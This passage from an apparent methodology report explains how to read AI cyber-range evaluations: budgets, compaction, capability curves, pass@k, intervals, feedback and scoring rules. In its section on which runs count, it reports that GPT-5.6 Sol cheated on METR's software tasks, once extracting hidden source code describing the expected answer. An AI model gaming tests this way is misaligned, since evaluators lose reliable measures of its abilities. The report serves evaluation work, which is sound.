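| Setting | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| Window | Its size in tokens, and any lower limit the scaffold applies |
| Trigger | The token count or percentage at which compaction starts |
| Method | Summary, deletion or the provider's own service; the prompt and model for summaries; which text stays word for word |
| Note files | Whether the agent could write them, any instructions to do so, and what they contained at the start |
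| Resets | What the evaluator cleared between runs, including the range, the host, note files and the harness's own memory |

The evaluator should take the window size from the run, not from the model's product page. When Inspect can't identify a model's window, it prints a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens. If Inspect didn't recognise an unreleased model with a million-token window, it could start compacting at about 115,000 tokens, because the default trigger is 90% of the assumed window.

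It also helps to publish how many compactions each run had and when they happened. If several agents abandon a promising route just after a compaction, the evaluator can check whether the summaries left out something the agents needed.

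## Compute and time: how the score depends on the budget

No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would have reported that all the models failed, including the version of Mythos Preview that took over the network in six of ten attempts. The fifth entry in a capability profile, the budget, therefore records every limit on how long the agent could work and which limit ended each run.

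### Tokens, turns, hours and money

Evaluators state budgets in four units, each of which depends on something besides the agent's skill:

| Unit | What the cap limits | What else affects how far the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model processes | Whether the count includes rereading or only output; when the scaffold compacts the history |
| Turns | Replies from the model | How much the agent does in each reply |
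| Hours | Time from start to finish | Speed of the model's servers and of the host |
| Money | The provider's charges | Prices, caching, choice of provider |

A turn is one reply from the model, usually with a command in it. Some benchmarks call it a step or a round.

Turn caps favour agents that do a lot in each turn. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran a range of models on 39 Cybench challenges, three times each. GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per attempt and DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145, yet their total costs were similar, at $42 and $49. Most models gained little after about 50 calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving challenges after 800. A cap of 50 turns would therefore lower DeepSeek V4 Flash's score far more than GPT-5.5's, and a dollar cap would affect the two more evenly.

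The number of tokens used per turn or per hour varies even within one benchmark, so converting between these units requires data from real runs. McFadyen and colleagues did this for two software benchmarks. They recorded how many tokens each of their own runs had used by the point where the published limit would have stopped it, averaged the totals for each model and took the median across models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens, mainly because of rereading. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a command line, the published time limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, which came to about 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens. Twenty times as much time used only eight times as many tokens, probably because many runs had finished before the longer limit.

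Converting tokens into money requires knowing what kind of tokens they were. Providers charge more for text that the model writes than for text it reads. They charge much less for cached input, which is text that the provider has kept from an earlier call, such as the history of the run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists prices per million tokens of $12.50 for new input, $1.25 for cached input and $75 for output. The cost of a run in dollars is therefore

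12.50 × new input + 1.25 × cached input + 75 × output,

with each amount in millions of tokens. Suppose a run of 100 million tokens consists of 94 million cached, 5 million new and 1 million of output. It costs $255, and the output accounts for 29% of the bill although it makes up 1% of the tokens. If the cache fails and the evaluator pays full price for all the input, the same run costs about $1,310. Kassianik and colleagues found that cache misses did vary from run to run on the service they used for open models.

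OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% when a request contains more than 272,000 input tokens, so compacting an agent's history before that point avoids the higher prices.

Hours are the hardest budget unit to convert, because busy servers make runs take longer. A test with a token budget can also have less obvious time limits. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues stopped any tool call that lasted longer than 180 seconds and repeated any run in which a single model reply took more than 90 minutes.

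Readers often lack the numbers to attempt a conversion. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no cap on cost. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing the tokens, turns, hours and dollars each run used, even if only one of them had a cap.

### The capability curve

A capability curve shows how the score grows with the budget. McFadyen and colleagues build it from individual runs. For run i, let s_i be the final score (1 if the agent solves the task, 0 if it doesn't), and let κ_i be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The curve for that run is

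S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise,

where t is the budget. The capability curve is the mean over all N runs:

y(t) = (1/N) Σ_i S_i(t).

Suppose an agent solves a task in three of five runs, after 12, 30 and 70 million tokens. Its score is 20% with a budget of 12 million, 40% with 50 million and 60% with 100 million. On a range that gives partial credit, the curve for a single run rises each time the agent completes another step.

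One set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve, because the evaluator can count how many runs succeeded within any smaller budget. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget, which is reasonable if it doesn't know its limit, as in Kassianik and colleagues' tests. An agent that knew it had only 5 million tokens might skip a careful survey of the network and try something quicker.

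The curve can't fall, since a run keeps its credit. The important question is whether it was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from a doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, gives the gain per tenfold increase. If an agent scores 54% at 50 million tokens and 60% at a cap of 100 million, g is 6 / 0.30, or about 20 points per tenfold increase. The 60% is then a lower bound on what the agent can do, because a larger budget would probably raise it. If the same growth continued, the agent would reach 66% at 200 million tokens and 80% at a billion, but the curve could flatten just past the cap.

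McFadyen and colleagues count growth (g) below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak, which is a very low threshold. Their CTF data contain 71 tasks with five runs each, or 355 runs per model. One extra success between 25 and 50 million tokens adds 0.28 points, which gives a g of 0.94. Two extra successes give 1.9, enough for the curve to count as still rising. On a single range with ten runs, each scored only as complete or failed, g is almost useless because a single late success raises it from zero to 33.

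A flat curve can also have several causes. On The Last Ones, the curves for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview already had a high average and less room to improve. A turn cap or timeout can also flatten a curve by ending runs before they use up their token budget.

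### What larger budgets add on cyber tasks

AISI's first paper on its ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens. Runs with the same model and budget varied widely. Bowley notes in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Opus 4.6's runs on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens reached between 11 and 22 steps. With so much variation, comparing a few short runs with a few separate long ones could easily give a wrong idea of the budget's effect. Taking the scores at both budgets from the same long runs avoids this.

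AISI and Irregular tested the effect on shorter tasks, as described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. The budgets were much larger than usual, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

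AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, so the gain is about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another 5.4 points would take 50 million more tokens per attempt, and the next 5.4 would take a further 100 million.

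AISI ran the older and newer models in the same type of scaffold, so comparing them gives fairly good evidence that the ability to use a large budget comes from the model. But outsiders can't repeat tests on private tasks, and AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

McFadyen and colleagues later pooled AISI's data for more models, with budgets of 50 million tokens on CTF tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. All ten models with CTF results were still improving at the cap, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones. Newer models solved more CTF tasks, even when McFadyen and colleagues counted only tasks that a model had solved in at least two of five runs. On those tasks, newer models also succeeded more consistently and used fewer output tokens. A newer model may therefore need a smaller budget than its predecessor on easy tasks and still benefit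 from a much larger one on hard tasks. But AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

More spending doesn't help with every kind of security work. Kassianik and colleagues also gave agents 31 questions about attacks recorded in a fictional company's logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within what chance could produce. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that the extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the important piece of evidence.

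### Why AISI reports a 25% gain on software tasks and its paper about one point

AISI's summary of this research and the paper behind it seem to disagree about software tasks. The summary gives a gain of about 25% from larger budgets on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, while McFadyen and colleagues give gains of about one point or less beyond typical published budgets. The two sources start from different baselines:

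| Source and benchmark | Starting budget | Final budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, both benchmarks | 1 million tokens | 10 million | About 25% |
| McFadyen and colleagues, TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

All three results can be true if the agents made most of their progress in the first several million tokens. The budgets in the paper's SWE-Bench Pro comparison are all larger than those in AISI's. AISI's 25% could mean either percentage points or a relative increase, such as a rise from 40% to 50%.

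It is also unclear what counts as a "typical" budget. Published limits on TerminalBench correspond to anywhere from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. AISI notes that scores keep improving at ten times the typical budget, and it seems to treat the low end of that range as typical. McFadyen and colleagues used the high end as the baseline for the gain they measured.

The TerminalBench score rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget also rose by only 37%, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. That works out at about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives about 1 point, so its curve had nearly flattened in this setup, while the TerminalBench curve had not.

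### Time horizons and trends

AISI also expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. AISI uses a rate of 80% for its CTF tasks. The horizon depends heavily on the budget because longer tasks need more tokens.

AISI measured this by comparing the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete each task with the time a skilled person would need. The data covered 78 of AISI's own CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons. AISI summarises the relationship as thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. The Last Ones fits this pattern, since 30 million tokens for about 20 hours of expert work comes to 1.5 million tokens per hour.

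According to AISI, task length and the number of tokens needed are related by a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. This matches AISI's examples only if the exponent describes how task length grows with tokens. If it described how tokens grow with task length, an hour's task would need at most 60 times the few thousand tokens of a minute's task, which is less than the million in AISI's example. If task length grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.7, a task twice as long needs about 2.7 times as many tokens.

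A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. At 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, a cap of 2.5 million would stop even a very skilled agent on tasks longer than about an hour and 40 minutes. AISI estimates the best models' 80% horizon at roughly 2 hours under that cap, which probably reflects the cap more than the models' skill. At 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to roughly 14 hours. The same rate would allow tasks of about 33 hours, so skill presumably limits the models more than the cap does. The rate of 1.5 million comes from a single range and may not hold for shorter tasks, but the calculation shows how a token cap alone can produce a horizon.

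The cap also changes how fast models appear to improve. A small budget barely affects the scores of older models if they would have failed the longer tasks anyway, but it makes newer models fail tasks they could have completed with more tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, using the smaller budget. If that rate also held for the past year, a trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. A government planning its defences would want to know which trend it was looking at, though these figures are only an illustration because AISI's two estimates cover different periods.

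The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. AISI classes only 8 of the 70 tasks it uses for historical comparisons as expert level, so the estimate for long tasks probably depends on a few results. A larger budget doesn't change every comparison. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

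### The cost of a run and the cost of a success

A range run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI's comparison of open and closed models. The estimates for open-weight models were $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price. DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than 70 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 but didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5.

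AISI compared costs more fairly on tasks that both models in a pair had solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

These figures use the makers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other companies. The choice of provider can matter a lot. When Kassianik and colleagues averaged prices from three providers for each open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost the most per solved challenge, slightly more than Opus 4.8. The tasks and settings also differed, so the provider may not explain the whole difference. Still, a claim that an open model is 45 times cheaper should name the provider.

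An agent that fails cheaply is still no bargain. Irregular has therefore proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It usually falls and then rises as the budget grows. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, five of which would succeed after 8, 20, 25, 30 and 90 million tokens, and each million tokens costs $1:

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
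|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 1 | $98 | $98 |
| 30 million tokens | 4 | $263 | $66 |
| 100 million tokens | 5 | $673 | $135 |

The agent uses tokens on nine attempts that stop too early at the lowest cap, and on continuing five hopeless attempts at the highest. AISI recommends looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid wasting tokens. That budget is right for estimating what attacks would cost someone who can keep retrying, but not necessarily for finding out what the model can do. Here, an evaluator who stopped at 30 million tokens would miss the fifth success.

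At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens on CTF tasks, the average run cost around $10 and every run cost less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost from under $1 to nearly $100, depending on the challenge. A single run is therefore affordable, but repeating runs across many tasks is expensive.

Kassianik and colleagues made money the main limit in their tests and scored each model at more than one price. To find the score at a lower cap, they replayed the finished runs and counted a success only if the agent had spent no more than $0.80 by then:

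| Model | Score with an $0.80 cap | Score for the full run | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

DeepSeek V4 Flash led Opus 4.8 by about 20 points at $0.80 and by 12 in the full runs. A buyer with little money would therefore see a wider gap between the two models than a well-funded attacker would.

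DeepSeek V4 Flash's last solves were also its most expensive. The 12 it added above the $0.80 cap cost about $18, or $1.54 each, compared with an average of $0.34 for the 89 solves below it.

The paper's figures for cost per solve are higher than these, apparently because they divide the cost of all three attempts at each challenge by the average number of challenges solved with one attempt each. Opus 4.8's bill of $94.58 must cover more than 39 attempts, since 39 attempts capped at $2.10 each would cost at most $81.90. Under Irregular's definition, GPT-5.5's cost per success falls from $1.16 to about $0.39. The ranking of models hardly changes, but anyone comparing the dollar figures with another study's would be off by a factor of three.

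Refusals can make the cost per success misleadingly low. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success in Kassianik and colleagues' comparison, but it refused 106 of 117 attempts. Those refusals cost almost nothing, so they barely raised the average cost of its few successes. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole increase to the verification, because other conditions may have changed between the runs. Reports of cost per success should also give the success rate and the number of refusals.

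### Comparing an agent with a human expert

After the first complete solve of The Last Ones in April 2026, Bowley argued that an experienced person would still do the job more cheaply than Mythos Preview. Bowley started from a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6, which cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and Bowley assumed it would also need more tokens for the later steps, which gave a rough estimate of $880 per run. With three successes in ten attempts, each success would cost $2,900 to $3,500, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert working for 14 hours at UK rates.

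The estimate of $880 per run is probably too high. AISI capped runs at 100 million tokens, so at five times Opus 4.6's price a full run should cost about $400, unless Mythos Preview spent a much larger share of its tokens on writing new text rather than rereading it. With the same mix of tokens, a run would have to use about 220 million to cost $880. At $400 a run, three successes in ten runs work out to about $1,330 per success, which is less than Bowley's expert would cost. The later version succeeded six times in ten, which lowers the cost to about $670 per success. AISI's newer estimate that an expert would need 20 hours also raises the expert's cost to at least $2,500.

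Bowley was right to ask for the cost per success, including failed attempts, rather than the cost per run. But the comparison should also count the human expert's failed attempts. Bowley assumes that the expert succeeds every time, and AISI's 14 and 20 hours are estimates of how long the work takes without any failed attempts.

Later prices have made the objection much weaker. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, all of which succeeded. That would pay for about an hour of the expert's time at Bowley's rates, and hardly anyone could break into a hardened network of that kind in an hour. These costs cover only the model, and leave out the host, the people who set up the agent and, for a real attacker, the work of getting into a position to start.

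Falling prices also bear on whether AI progress depends on spending more and more each time a model runs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why that spending might grow. An agent may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Spending on the same task can grow only until hiring a person becomes cheaper, but growth in task size has no such limit because the human cost rises too. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came with larger tasks at similar relative cost. Its graphs use made-up data, so they aren't evidence for that view.

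AISI's time horizons allow a rough check. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made the horizon about seven times longer. The budget per hour of human work therefore nearly tripled, from about 1.25 million to 3.6 million tokens. Most of the extra budget went with larger tasks, but some of it went to using more tokens per hour of human work. Even so, the most expensive CTF run in AISI's earlier tests cost less than $60, while 14 hours of Bowley's expert would cost at least $1,750. A run on a model with Mythos Preview's prices might cost five times as much as that CTF run, which would still be less than a fifth of the human cost.

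This check compares budgets within one generation of models, but Redwood's question is about successive models. Giving an older and a newer model the same task is a better test. GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra did the same task for about 40% of that. Lower token prices could account for part of the saving, but higher spending can't explain the improvement, because the task became cheaper.

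## Repeated attempts, feedback and scoring

A model that takes over a network in three runs out of ten has a success rate of 30%. Those runs also suggest that someone who used it ten times would probably take over the network at least once. A score could describe either result, so the profile has to give the number of attempts, what the agent learned about its progress during each one, and how the evaluator calculated the score from the runs.

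### One attempt or any of several

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 66% in three attempts, 83% in five and 97% in ten. A criminal who would settle for any one of ten similarly weak companies therefore has a 97% chance of getting in, while an intruder who wants one particular company has a 30% chance if a first failure would alert its security team.

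The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and p stays the same. Notes carried over from earlier runs break these assumptions, and so does an outage that spoils several runs at once. A subtler mistake is to put an average over many tasks into the formula. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities per run in *AgentCyberRange*. The formula predicts that three runs together would find 41%, but they found only 28%.

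The formula fails here because some vulnerabilities were much easier to find than others. GPT-5.5's three runs produced 53 finds covering 31 different vulnerabilities, 17 of which turned up in at least two runs. This means it found 5 of the 110 vulnerabilities in all three runs, 12 in two runs, 14 in one run and 79 in none. Further attempts add little when the agent finds the same easy vulnerabilities again.

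Working task by task avoids the problem. If an agent succeeded in c of its n runs at a task, the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The evaluator then averages the result over the tasks, as McFadyen and colleagues did. For GPT-5.5's web results, this gives 16% for one attempt, 24% for two and 28% for three. It gives no estimate for more attempts than the evaluator ran.

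### What the pass@k labels mean

Papers usually write the chance of success within k attempts as pass@k, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Some authors add to this notation or change its meaning.

*CAI* (2025), the paper on the open-source agent of that name, defines pass_100@1 as solving a task on the first attempt with at most 100 interactions with the model. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) used pass_100@1 for CTF tasks and pass_200@1 for ten cyber ranges. The 200 is presumably also a cap on interactions, so pass_200@1 would mean one longer attempt, not 200 attempts. With one attempt at each of the ten ranges, GPT-5 scored 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%, a difference of one range.

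A "first attempt" result can also involve selection afterwards. *CAI* compared its agent with people on 54 exercises, using the best-performing combination of model and agent design for each exercise. If several combinations tried an exercise, the published result is closer to pass@k than to pass@1. The human results had a similar advantage because they came from the best person on each exercise.

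*AgentCyberRange* gives three figures for each model. Its "Pass@3 (Max)" is what other papers call pass@3. Its "Pass@3 (Avg.)" is the average success rate of the three attempts, which makes it an estimate of pass@1 despite the name. The choice changes the order of the models on the network tasks without hints:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 (Avg.) | Pass@3 (Max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
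| Qwen 3.7 Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |

Opus 4.7 is joint fourth on Pass@1 and second on the other two measures. The average is the best of the three for comparing success per attempt because it uses all the runs.

### How little ten runs prove

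An exact 95% interval gives the success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes in ten runs, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would also happen 2.5% of the time.

| Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
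| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones (3 of 10 and 6 of 10) overlap across most of their length. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12 on Zero Energy still allows for a model that fails one run in four. (The 78% limit mentioned earlier for those runs is higher because it puts the whole 5% on one side.)

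The 97% chance of success in ten attempts is also uncertain if the 30% comes from only ten runs. At the bottom of the interval, 7% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 50%.

More runs would help, but a hundred would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. More runs also wouldn't correct for a fault in the range, such as the misconfigured router, because it affects every run in the same way.

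The number of runs also affects which model is credited as the first to complete a range. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 41% chance of completing the range at least once in five runs and a 65% chance in ten. McFadyen and colleagues report that published tests on The Last Ones have used five to ten runs per model. A claim that a model "has completed the range" should therefore include the number of runs.

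### Telling the agent whether it succeeded

In AISI's cyber tests, the agent learned whether it had completed the task. An agent without this feedback may stop too soon. *AgentCyberRange*, for example, let agents end a run once they believed they had finished.

AISI's cyber data can't be used to measure how much the feedback helped, because every run had it. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of feedback on six models, using five benchmarks in other fields. In one condition, the model was told after each answer only that the answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

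Both conditions allowed up to 999 answers per run, though a second model ended runs that kept repeating the same answer. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The table shows how many points the models gained between their first answer and the end of the run:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
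| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Extra answers helped on every benchmark, even without feedback. Feedback reliably raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but its effect on the other three could be due to chance.

Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from guessing. The answers are short, so a model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent this, but other questions may also have only a few plausible answers. The models typically needed 12 or 13 answers to get most of their improvement on this benchmark, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro.

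The gains without feedback also somewhat overstate the practical benefit, because a user who can't check the answers wouldn't know which one to use. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Whether feedback makes a cyber test unrealistic depends on the goal. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code. Intruders often have such a check. They can try a stolen password to see if it works, and an agent that has taken control of a machine can usually see that it has.

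A real intruder looking for a company's research can't be sure that the files they found are the important ones, or that the database isn't a decoy. In a test, an evaluator's message that the task is complete removes this uncertainty. A real intruder also doesn't know whether the security team has noticed them, so a test that gave the agent this information would be too easy.

The profile should quote the feedback messages and state how many answers the agent could submit. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 28 did not give a limit on submissions.

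### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 100 million tokens can use them all on one run or divide them among ten. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on the five non-cyber benchmarks by counting only the successes in their existing runs that came within the first tenth of the budget.

At the full budget, ten short runs beat one long run by 28 points on HealthBench (78% versus 50%) and by 19 on Humanity's Last Exam (61% versus 42%). The advantage was 3 points on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 on TerminalBench. On those three benchmarks, the ten short runs scored higher only when the total budget was near the maximum, at roughly 5 to 10 million tokens for TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each short run ended before the model had made enough progress.

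The difference probably comes from how much work a restart discards. HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam consist of questions, so restarting loses little. In the other three benchmarks, the model uses tools in an environment that keeps its earlier work, so restarting loses more.

Restarting sets an agent back especially far in a cyber range, because it loses every machine and password it has captured. Completing the range The Last Ones has taken at least 30 million tokens, so if a budget of 100 million tokens were split into ten equal runs, all ten would presumably fail.

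On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though this result comes from only 12 problems. If the same trend holds on cyber ranges, tests that rely on many short runs will increasingly understate what the best models can do.

Counting any success among many attempts also gives the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. The model that graded Humanity's Last Exam accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, or about 0.05%. By the formula for repeated attempts, it would wrongly pass about 0.5% of questions after ten wrong answers each, far too few to explain a 19-point gain. Checking a flag should produce almost no such errors.

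### Average progress or full completion

On a range that gives partial credit, the average number of steps and the number of complete runs can rank two models differently. Suppose model A completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten runs and gets stuck at step 8 in the other seven, while model B gets stuck at step 22 in all ten. B has the higher average, 22 steps to A's 15.2, although only A has taken over the network.

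Completion matters more for judging danger, particularly if the attacker can retry, but the average is more useful for tracking progress because it can rise for years before any model completes the range. B may also be closer to reliable success than A if only a single missing skill stops it at step 22.

The measures were consistent with each other for the early version of Mythos Preview. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in ten runs. The seven incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps, still above Opus 4.6's overall average of 16, so the complete runs weren't the only reason for Mythos Preview's higher score.

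*AgentCyberRange* counts compromised machines instead of steps. It checks for a marker file that the agent must leave on each machine, and some tasks require the marker to be in a place that only an administrator can reach. The total across all eight networks hides large differences between networks. The best agents took over nearly all of some networks and got no further than the entry point on others. Publishing the result of every run on every network would let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

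### Which runs count

An evaluator also has to decide what to do with runs in which the agent broke the rules. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

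| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard scoring rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating as success makes Sol's time horizon at least 24 times longer, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

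Counting the runs in which Sol cheated as failures assumes it would have failed without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Excluding them assumes Sol's other runs are typical, which is unlikely if it cheated mostly on tasks it found hard. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, it believes Sol's software and research abilities are not far beyond those of the best other models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

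Cheating is harder to define on a cyber range, where finding a way in that the designers didn't expect is part of the skill. As with the Zero Energy router, the rule could depend on whether the agent's route runs through the imitation company's own systems or the infrastructure that runs the test. The evaluator should write the rule down before seeing the results and publish the score both with and without the disputed runs. The evaluator should also publish the prompt with the rule, because METR believes the prompt's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

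Strict rules can also deny credit for real attacks. *AgentCyberRange* checks each web attack against its list of 110 vulnerabilities. Its agents found genuine flaws outside the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, an image-generation program, but these did not raise their scores.

Excluding refusals can also have a large effect on a score. *AgentCyberRange* left 12 refused network runs out of Opus 4.7's score. The paper mentions them alongside the results for the setting without hints, which had 24 runs per model (three on each of eight networks). If all 12 came from that setting, counting them as failures would roughly halve Opus 4.7's average, from 15% to about 7.5%, and move it from second place to fifth.

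By contrast, leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy made little difference. Its 11 successes in 11 runs are compatible with any success rate above about 72%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would give 11 successes in 12, which is compatible with rates from 62% to nearly 100%.

Excluding interrupted runs can bias a score when successes and failures take different amounts of time. Suppose half of an agent's runs would succeed after 5 hours and the other half would fail after 40, and the equipment has a 1% chance of breaking down in any hour. About 95% of the successful runs would finish, but only 67% of the failures. The agent's success rate among finished runs would then be 59% instead of 50%. Repeating each interrupted run from the start doesn't fix this, because long runs are still more likely to be interrupted. Resuming from a saved copy of the agent and the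 range would avoid the bias. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should publish how long each interrupted run had lasted and how far the agent had got.

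## Collaboration: human help and several agents

An agent that gets through a network alone can receive the same score as one that needed a person to point it to the right server. The seventh entry in a capability profile therefore records the people and other agents that took part in a run. Human help and the number of agents are separate settings, since one person can steer a single agent or a team of ten.

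### Levels of human help

| Level | What the person does during the run | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| No human | Nothing | The agent alone |
| Maintenance | Restarts stuck processes without commenting on the attack | The agent alone, with fewer technical faults |
| Steering | Follows the agent's progress and suggests what to try | The agent plus the person's judgement |
| Expert with an AI assistant | Carries out the attack and asks the model for help with parts of it | The person, with the model as a tool |

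It can be hard to tell maintenance from steering. A program that has printed nothing for 20 minutes may have frozen, or it may be working through a long list of passwords. Someone who stops it has made a decision about the attack, even if they only meant to fix a fault.

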